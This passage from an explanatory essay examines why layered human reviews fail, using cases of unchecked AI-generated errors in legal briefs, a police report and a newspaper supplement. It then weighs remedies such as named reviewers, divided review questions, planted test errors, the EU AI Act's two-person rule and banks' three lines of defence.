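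The associate treated two groups of citations in the same document differently. He looked up the cases he had found himself and confirmed that they supported his argument, so he had the skill and at least some time to check citations. He trusted the others because he had once worked at Ellis George and respected its standards. A shortage of time may still have contributed, since a lawyer usually has to read a case to find it, while checking someone else's citation is extra work. But Wilner traced the false research to the outline, which fits the associate's account.

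All three were also in a hurry. Copeland was preparing for a trial set to start on 14 April, the day the brief was due, and the others were working on the brief over a weekend. He wrote that the firms had failed to check the citations "in our haste to meet the filing deadline". The declarations are good evidence of what each lawyer assumed, but given the hurry, they don't establish that anyone would have checked if they had known nobody else would.

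K&L Gates blocks its lawyers from using AI tools until they have been trained in them, and neither the partner nor the associate had access. The firm's rules made no difference because they governed only its own lawyers' use of AI, and this text came from a colleague at another firm, who had not said how he produced it.

#### A second chance to check

Wilner looked up several of the cited decisions because he found them persuasive and wanted to read more. On the afternoon of 14 April, he told the lawyers that he could not verify two of them. About two hours later, they filed a corrected version that dealt with those two citations but left about half a dozen other errors. The partner at K&L Gates later explained that he had been confident that the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had found, and that formatting difficulties had probably caused it.

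The lawyers treated a reader's spot check as a full one. Two bad citations in a small sample should have suggested there were more. If someone looks up six of the 27 at random and only two of the 27 are wrong, there is about a 4% chance of finding both. If nine are wrong, there is about a 68% chance of finding at least two. Wilner did not choose at random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they are a strong reason to check the other 25.

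After Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, they knew that checking was their job, and they found a second case that did not exist.

Wilner thought refiling the brief in this state was perhaps the worst part of the affair. He refused to consider the brief, denied the policyholder the documents she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the affair "a collective debacle" and did not penalise any individual.

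The lawyers were trying to avoid penalties when they wrote their declarations, and "I thought it had been checked" is a more respectable explanation than "I didn't bother". K&L Gates argued in its defence that it had no reason to doubt citations from a trusted colleague. But the lawyers were under oath, each also admitted a failure of their own, and Wilner found no reason to disbelieve them.

### A review that missed the errors

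A year later, something similar happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm that advises OpenAI on using AI safely. In April 2026, partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion containing invented citations. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes the apology and counts roughly 40 corrections across several documents, including some to mistakes people had made without AI.

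Unlike the two firms in *Lacey*, Sullivan & Cromwell had set up checks for this problem. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules and instructed them in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that those who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that a separate citation review had missed the errors.

That wording does not identify the cause. The reviewers may have trusted the people who prepared the motion and skipped the citations, looked at them too quickly, or never received the whole document. The passages that Above the Law quotes contain no explanation from the reviewers, so the case is evidence that a layer of review failed, but not that either of Hollnagel's rules was the reason. Above the Law suggests that lawyers edit less strictly when AI has been used, which is plausible, but it is a guess in this firm's case.

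According to Insurance Journal (2026), another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught the mistakes. In *Lacey*, too, a reader outside the two firms noticed the errors. Neither reader had taken part in the failed review, and both had their own reasons for looking up the citations.

### A football match that never took place

The most detailed official account from 2026 concerns a British police force. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group for large public events in Birmingham recommended that Aston Villa football club give no tickets to Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters for a match the following month. West Midlands Police had told the group that it preferred a ban. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the force for a written report on its evidence.

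The force supplied the report on 24 October. In it, the police said Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the affair for the home secretary. Cooke (2026) reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee at the force traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination".

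The false match had circulated for seven weeks. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the chief constable wrote that the force's intelligence manager had run the search on 5 September and that the results went by email the same day to the "silver commander", the officer planning the operation. The silver commander put the match in the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it.

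The force's intelligence structure might have caught the error, but Cooke found that some of the information in the report had not passed through it, and that the officer commanding intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. Anyone who received the report could see that senior officers had approved it, but not that some of its contents had missed the usual scrutiny. The compliance reviewer at the insurance company is in much the same position.

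Not all of the errors came from AI. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam at 5,000. The force's own records gave about 2,000, so someone at the force could have found the discrepancy by checking them. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the true figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers only in connection with a match in Paris.

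Cooke does not report that anyone at the force said they had relied on a colleague to check. The silver commander may have assumed that anything from the intelligence manager was already reliable, but Cooke's letter does not confirm this. Cooke's own explanation is that confirmation bias led officers, who had come to expect trouble from the visiting supporters, to overstate the evidence for it. This explains the exaggerated descriptions of violence in Amsterdam better than it explains an invented fixture.

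It is also unclear how much the AI search affected the ban. The advisory group made its recommendation eight days before it received the report, although its chair intended to use the report to reconsider the question. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee later went further than Cooke, saying in its report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, as quoted by Sky News, that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot and that senior officers had repeated them to the advisory group and to MPs. According to a Commons statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the force had not yet authorised the use of AI and had not compared the information with other sources.

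The chief constable had twice denied that the force used AI for the report, once to Cooke's inspectors and once to MPs, before learning on 9 January of the Copilot search. Because he didn't know how the claim originated, he couldn't tell anyone else how much checking it needed.

These findings are provisional. Cooke called his views preliminary, and the police complaints body, the IOPC (2026), said in August that it was investigating the former chief constable, three other officers and a member of staff.

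### A reading list that nobody had to check

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement that recommended books, more than half of which did not exist. Tribune Chronicle's *Fictional fiction* (2025) reports that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for his research and not checked the results. King Features, which had sold the supplement to the newspapers, fired him.

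A few minutes' work would have exposed the problem. If at least half of the titles on a list are invented, someone who looks up three at random has at least an 87% chance of finding a false one. The list went unchecked because nobody at the *Sun-Times* had been given the task. A spokesman for the newspaper's owner told 404 Media for *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that no one in the company had reviewed the supplement, and that the company had historically not reviewed inserts it bought.

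In an email quoted in NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, Buscaglia wrote that the *Sun-Times* trusted the content it bought to be accurate. If he is right, the newspaper had turned the checked-earlier rule into a standing arrangement. An editor who skips a review under pressure knows it was skipped and can restore it on a quieter day, but once an organisation has removed a review, its staff may have no reason to think about it again.

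Readers of the *Sun-Times* could also reasonably suppose that an editor there had read the list. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* reports that Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the newspaper's owner, acknowledged that it had failed to make clear that people outside its newsroom had produced the section.

The *Sun-Times* and *Lacey* cases both involved AI text that passed from one organisation to another without a proper check, but they call for different responses. In *Lacey*, the lawyers all knew that someone had to check the citations but were wrong about who had done it. The newspaper had no review at all, so telling its staff not to rely on one another would have achieved nothing.

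### Why inquiries cannot show how common this is

*Lacey* is one well-documented case, which is enough to show that both rules can operate in the same sequence and leave nobody checking. Inquiries are a poor guide to how often this happens, because nobody holds one when an unchecked document turns out to be correct.

Suppose a company has three reviewers approve each of 10,000 documents, 100 of which contain a serious error. For one document in five, the reviewers all rely on one another and nobody checks. For the rest, each reviewer independently finds 70% of the errors, so together they find 97.3%.

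| | Nobody checks | All three check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Documents with a serious error | 20 | 80 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | About 2 |

The reviewers checked four documents out of five, but an investigator who studied all 22 failures would find that nobody had checked in about nine cases out of ten, and could easily conclude that the reviewers hardly ever did their jobs. The investigator would also never see the 1,980 unchecked documents that caused no trouble.

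The same problem affects counts of failures. Above the Law mentions that the researcher Damien Charlotin has catalogued more than a thousand court cases involving AI hallucinations. Nobody can turn this count into a rate without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The catalogue also includes only errors that someone noticed, so it would grow if judges and opposing lawyers became more suspicious.

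Patient Safety Solutions notes that Hollnagel regards investigating failures and ignoring successes as another trade-off of thoroughness for efficiency. The Defense Science Board partly avoided this trade-off at Minot by interviewing crews not involved in the incident. Those crews were also confused about what "verify" meant, so the Board could say that the problem went beyond a few careless people on one day. It still could not tell how often crews had skipped the checks when the missiles were harmless.

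Hindsight makes a skipped check look more obviously wrong than it did beforehand. An investigator in *Lacey* already knows that the outline contained false cases. The associate had an outline from a senior lawyer whose standards he knew, and assuming it had been checked would probably have caused no harm in most weeks. Copeland wrote that "in hindsight" he should have checked the citations or asked his colleagues to. Hindsight makes the case weaker evidence that the lawyers were unusually negligent, but it does not excuse them, because they had a professional duty to verify what they filed.

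An inquiry's purpose also affects which explanation it finds. Wilner asked who was responsible, so he received an account of each lawyer's assumptions. The Defense Science Board looked for systemic causes, and its public report is about procedures and organisation, with very little on what individual crew members were thinking. This difference may partly explain why reliance on colleagues is prominent in *Lacey* but barely visible in the Minot report.

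To learn how common such reliance is, an employer would have to examine documents that had caused no complaint. The insurance company could pick 100 approved supplier reports at random and, before anyone knew whether the figures were right, ask the three people who signed each one whether they had opened the accounts.

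## Ways to keep each check real, and what they cost

If the insurance company took that sample, it might learn that hardly anyone opens the accounts. It could then order all three people to open them every time. If a full check takes half an hour, the three checks would take an hour and a half per report, and a compliance reviewer who can't read accounts would still miss the error. The laboratory experiments gave some support to two less burdensome changes, hiding earlier results from later checkers and telling people to expect individual feedback. Other remedies change where people check, what they look for, or how the company finds out whether they looked.

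### Thoroughness at critical transitions

In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel proposes insisting on thoroughness only where work passes from one part of a system to another, if people know that the transition is critical to both productivity and safety. He thinks demanding thoroughness of everyone is unrealistic, although accident investigators often do so in effect when they recommend that people follow procedures. Productivity would collapse, as it does when staff work to rule, and safety would not necessarily improve. But letting everyone put efficiency first would endanger the system, perhaps quite soon.

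This addresses the checked-earlier rule where people have the least reason to rely on it. Members of a team often know how their colleagues work, but someone who receives a document from another team usually sees only the finished product. In *Lacey*, one law firm sent another an outline containing the unchecked citations. In the Danish case, an incidental finding could get lost between a hospital and a general practitioner.

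Suppose a full check of the figures takes half an hour and finds 70% of the errors, and checkers miss errors independently unless they skip the same figures.

| Who checks the figures | Hours per 1,000 reports | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One person, every figure | 500 | 70% |
| Three people, the same half of the figures | 750 | 49% |
| Three people, half the figures at random | 750 | 73% |
| Three people, every figure | 1,500 | 97.3% |

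One dependable check at a handover finds nearly as many errors as three checks that each cover a random half of the work, and it takes two-thirds of the time. It still misses 30% of the errors, so a company that can't tolerate that must pay for more checks.

The company also has to know, before something goes wrong, which transitions are critical. Hollnagel says this requires studying how the parts of a system depend on one another, rather than how they fail. Hounsgaard did this for the CT reports, but it takes time, and some transitions are easy to overlook. At West Midlands Police, for example, the false football match entered the planning process in an email of search results.

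Requiring thoroughness doesn't guarantee it, either. The moment before a patient receives a medicine is one of the most critical transitions in a hospital, yet the nurses in Sydney made only 1% of the compulsory independent checks.

### Naming one reviewer

When a request goes to a whole team, each member can expect someone else to deal with it. Naming one person reduces this diffusion of responsibility by removing that expectation. In the volunteer's dilemma, this corresponds to choosing an equilibrium in which one particular person acts.

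In spring 2023, Meta ran a randomised trial in which its system assigned some code reviews to a named individual instead of only a team. The trial included 12,500 programmers who submitted code for review. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that code changes spent 11.6% less time in review when a named individual was assigned. The time people spent on each review did not change significantly.

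Reviewers therefore seem to have started sooner but worked much as before. That fits diffusion of responsibility better than social loafing, because people were slow to treat the review as theirs but apparently worked no less hard once they had. The trial measured speed, not how many faults reviewers caught, so it doesn't show that naming someone makes a check more thorough. At the insurance company, all three people already have their names on the form, but the company would have to state on it which of them is to open the accounts.

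Meta later combined a named reviewer with extra scrutiny of its riskiest code. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes, all among the 5% that a language model rated most likely to cause a fault. The system assigned an additional reviewer to each change. Engineers who tried to merge their change without approval from that reviewer, or from another highly recommended one, saw a warning. To proceed, they had to give a reason or add a plan for safely undoing the change.

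Reviewers commented more and authors made more revisions. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. These results are encouraging, but the risk score is a model's prediction, and the trial did not count the defects reviewers found. Authors may also have revised their code because of the warning rather than the extra reviewer.

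The 0.45% increase in reviewing time is a little suspicious, because another full review would normally add much more. If the figure includes everyone's time, either the additional reviewer looked only briefly or the others did less because they knew of the extra check. If it measures how long the author waited, it leaves out most of the time the extra reviewer spent.

Choosing the right reviewer also matters. Engineers had complained that the system sometimes recommended people who lacked the relevant background. To get quick reviews, it used a model that predicted who would respond. Paraspatki and colleagues built a new model that favoured people who had recently worked on the same files or with the same author. In a second trial, on more than 5,000 changes, the reviewers it recommended wrote 9.94% more comments and gave 7.77% more approvals. The extra comments suggest closer attention,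 but the extra approvals may not, since an approval takes only a click.

A named reviewer can also become a bottleneck. Meta let authors and reviewers reassign the job if the named person was unavailable or lacked the background. If the insurance company named a single accountant to check 1,000 reports at half an hour each, the work would take 500 hours, or about a third of a working year. Without that time, the accountant would be as rushed as the compliance reviewer is now, and everyone else could more easily justify not checking.

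### Giving each reviewer a different question

Naming a checker achieves little if that person doesn't know what to look for. Watson and Sides found widespread differences in how staff at a British nuclear operator understood the terms for various checks. They suggest that managers ask themselves whether five workers chosen at random would describe a given check in the same way. In their view, a checker should know which failure the check is meant to catch and its consequences. The checker should also know whether to confirm that a task was done, done correctly, or done at the right time.

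At the insurance company, the author could compare every figure with the accounts, the manager could check whether the conclusions follow from the figures, and the compliance reviewer could confirm the disclosures. Nobody could then skip a question by assuming that a colleague was answering it too. Dividing the questions this way addresses both of Hollnagel's rules about other people's checks and can reduce shared blind spots. Watson and Sides recommend that independent checkers work at different times and places and use different sources of information, so that the first checker's judgement doesn't influence the second's.

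Dividing the questions among reviewers saves time but gives up redundancy. Suppose a third of the errors fall under each question, and each of three reviewers spends ten minutes on one question and finds 70% of the errors there. Together they would find 70% of all the errors in a combined half hour, or 85% if concentrating on one question let each of them find 85%. Three people who each checked everything would find 97.3% but take a combined hour and a half.

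The greater danger is that one person's lapse can leave a question unanswered. If the author doesn't open the accounts, nobody checks the figures, because the other two have been told to check other things. A company might assign two people to the question where an error would do the most damage and one to each of the others.

A question can also be left with nobody responsible for it, like the safety of the cladding at Grenfell Tower. A manager who divides up a review should first list what could be wrong with the document and then assign a person to each item, instead of starting with the people and what each usually does.

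There is little direct evidence for this remedy. Littlewood and colleagues' argument for mixing different kinds of check is mathematical, and Watson and Sides drew their recommendations from earlier research and their work at the nuclear operator, not from a trial. Their suggestion that takes the least effort is a short checklist that specifies which values to check and from which source, and leaves out low-risk items. An item such as "Debt figure, from page 12 of the accounts" is harder to tick absent-mindedly than "figures verified".

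### Planting known errors

Airport screeners search for weapons that almost never appear, which makes the weapons easier to miss. Cymek describes how airports therefore insert artificial images of threats into the X-rays, a measure known as threat image projection. Making targets more common is meant to help screeners detect real ones. The airport also knows how many artificial targets it has inserted.

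The insurance company could do the same with figures. Suppose that over several months it changes one figure in each of 50 reports before they reach a reviewer, and the reviewer finds 20 of the changes. The estimated detection rate is 40%. Because 50 is a small sample, the company should also calculate a range. If p is the share found, n is the number planted and z is 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% range as

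[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

| Errors planted | Errors found | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

The company can learn almost nothing from five planted errors, but with fifty it can conclude that the reviewer is probably not finding 70% of errors, the rate in most of the examples above.

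The company can use the planted errors to estimate how likely the reviewer was to notice a mistake and how many real mistakes remain, neither of which it could learn from a signature. If the reviewer found eight real errors in the same period, a detection rate of 40% implies that there were about 20, so about 12 got through. With the range of 28% to 54%, the number that got through is between about seven and 21.

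A company can also use planted errors to test whether two reviewers miss the same things, provided that neither sees what the other found. Suppose each finds 30 of the 50 planted errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about eight, and together they would find about 42 (84%). If they both miss 15, they find only 35 together (70%), and the second reviewer adds little because the two tend to miss the same errors. The company could not learn this from the signatures or from a count of the errors each person reports.

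Telling reviewers about the planted errors should weaken several causes of skipped checks. Each reviewer's results become visible, which should reduce loafing. A reviewer who knows the next report may contain a planted error also has less reason to rely on a colleague's long record of clean reports. Planting errors doesn't help a reviewer who has only two minutes per report, although a measured detection rate of 40% would be a good argument for giving that reviewer more time.

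#### How reviewers learn to spot the plants

The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If whoever plants them always adds a zero, reviewers will learn to look for extra zeros. They might then find 45 of the 50 planted errors but only 40% of the real ones. The company would think that reviewers miss 10% of real errors, when they miss 60%.

Reviewers can also recognize planted errors that always arrive at the end of the month, in reports from one department, or in a slightly different typeface. Colleagues may warn one another that a test is under way, and then work carefully until it ends. To avoid this, the company could reuse real mistakes by people or AI systems and spread them thinly through the year. It could also compare the planted errors that reviewers catch with the real errors that surface later. If reviewers catch every planted mistake about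 money while customers keep finding real ones, the planted mistakes are too easy.

A planted error that the checker misses stays in the document until someone removes it, so the company needs a list of every planted error and a reliable way to reverse each one before the report takes effect. Otherwise the test becomes one of the harmful additions that Sagan warned about. If creating, recording and removing each error takes 15 minutes, 50 errors take 12.5 hours, compared with 500 hours for one full check of 1,000 reports.

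Planting enough errors to keep reviewers alert would take more work than planting enough to measure their performance. If one report in 100 contains a real error, the company would have to plant errors in about 90 of every 1,000 reports to raise the proportion to one in ten. Reviewers might also start to assume that any strange figure is a test. Cymek mentions the airport practice without testing it, and looking for the outline of a weapon is a different job from comparing numbers with accounts. The case for planting errors is therefore stronger as a way to measure checking than as a way to improve it.

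### Removing a layer that adds little

Organisations often add a check after something goes wrong. Watson and Sides call this a "knee-jerk" reaction when nobody has considered how the new check might fail or disrupt other work. They recommend adding a check only if no engineered control would prevent the error, and then periodically reviewing whether each check is effective.

Removing a weak check means people can no longer rely on it. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 50 wrong figures. The author finds 70% of them. The manager, who reads only the summaries, finds 5% of the rest, and the compliance reviewer, who now opens the accounts, finds 70% of what remains. About 4.3 wrong figures get through, compared with 4.5 without the manager's check. The author could make up the difference by finding 71.5% instead of 70%, and might well do so on learning that one fewer person will look at the figures.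 If the manager spends ten minutes on each report, removing the check also saves the company about 167 hours.

The number of errors a manager reports is a poor guide to how well that manager checks, so the company should plant errors after the author has finished and count how many the manager catches. Removing the check without this test would be an example of Hollnagel's organisational rule of reducing redundancy. The manager may also have another job, such as judging whether to use the supplier at all, and can keep doing it after someone else takes over checking the figures.

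The best evidence that removing checks can be safe comes from the Swedish mammography trial, in which an AI system chose which scans got a second reader. Hospitals that stopped double-checking medicines also had encouraging results, though the evidence is weaker. In both settings, people kept some way to check the riskiest cases or notice harm. A company that learns of its mistakes only years later has less justification for removing a check.

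### A law that requires two people

Lawmakers sometimes require more than one checker. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and its fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from a distance by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on an identification by such a system unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

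The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For systems already in use by then, it generally applies only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 14's two-person rule addresses some of the reasons second checks fail. It requires competence and training, which address a lack of skill, and authority, which should help a junior employee who disagrees with a senior one. Both people must confirm the match, so one objection is enough to stop it. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output.

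That warning is about relying on the machine, though, and Article 14(5) doesn't mention the risk of the two people relying on each other. "Separately" suggests that each must make their own comparison, but the text doesn't explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. It also doesn't require them to use different evidence. If both compare the same blurred photograph with the same proposed match, the same resemblance may mislead both.

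Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches, 20 of them false, and one verifier would accept 30% of the false ones, or six. If a second verifier's mistakes are independent of the first's, 1.8 would get past both. At the level Swain and Guttmann call high dependence, 3.9 would. At five minutes per match, the second verifier's work takes 83 hours, so catching each additional false match takes about 20 hours if the checks are independent and about 40 if they are highly dependent.

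Requiring two confirmations also blocks more correct matches. If each person independently rejects 5% of the 980 correct matches, one person would block 49 and two would block about 96. That may be acceptable when a false match could lead to someone losing their liberty. But the agencies that the law may exempt include police and border agencies, whose mistakes are most likely to have that result.

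### The three lines of defence

Banks have relied on layered control for decades. In the "three lines of defence" model, business units manage the risks they take, risk and compliance departments oversee them, and internal auditors test whether the other two are doing their jobs. According to Britain's financial regulator, a number of firms had already adopted this approach by 2003.

Ten years later, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) wrote in *Changing Banking for Good* that the model appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It said that responsibilities had become blurred, accountability had been diluted, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge front-line colleagues effectively. Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* reproduces the passage.

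Defenders of the model replied that banks had applied it badly. The Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, welcomed the Commission's report in *Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors welcomes banking commission focus on accountability*, reading it as a criticism of banks for blurring the three lines. The Commission's own wording was more critical of the model. The consultancy Oliver Wyman argued in 2015 that the model seemed ineffective mainly because firms were reluctant to commit to it. In its experience, clients consistently adopted the three lines, but few had real confidence in them.

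The defenders reasonably point out that, on paper, the model gives each line a different question, so three groups shouldn't end up relying on one another for the same check. A bank loses that division when it lets its compliance department take over decisions from the business. But auditors and consultants earn their living partly from the model, and if every failure is put down to bad application, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. If capable firms keep failing to make the model work, the difficulty of applying it is a defect in the model.

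According to IIA-Australia's *Submission to the Financial Services Royal Commission* (2018), critics faulted Commonwealth Bank in Australia for failing to implement the three lines effectively despite several attempts. Yet the bank's internal auditors, its last line of checking, did find serious misconduct and compliance problems, and the board's audit committee was told about them. An inquiry by the banking regulator found weaknesses in how the bank passed such problems upwards and a lack of urgency in resolving them. Planted errors would have exposed these weaknesses only if the bank had also recorded what happened after someone reported one.

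More recent defenders of the three lines model concede more of its problems. FMSB's *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from an industry body for financial markets, supports the model but lists disputed accountability, excessive duplication, isolated knowledge and doubts about expertise among its difficulties. Chartered IIA's *Internal control failure* examines firms that regulators had fined, many of which had well-resourced internal audit departments. It recommends that internal auditors periodically check the work of compliance and risk staff, who form the second line. This adds work for the auditors, but a bank could use it to find out whether its second line is really checking, if the auditors test some of the underlying decisions instead of confirming that the forms are complete.

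Neither side compares similar banks with and without the three lines, so the dispute remains a matter of interpretation. The Commission was also explaining a banking crisis, so it had more reason to study controls that failed than controls that worked.

The Commission had a similar complaint about credit ratings, which are checks by outsiders. Rating agencies usually take payment from the companies whose products they rate, but even regulators had come to use their ratings as a convenient shorthand for risk. For sales to customers, the Commission recommended that banks commission periodic independent checks of whether customers understood the transactions they had entered into. A bank could do badly on such a check even if every customer had signed a disclosure form. The Commission also recommended that the regulator examine whether the banks' own methods of assessing customers' understanding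 were adequate.
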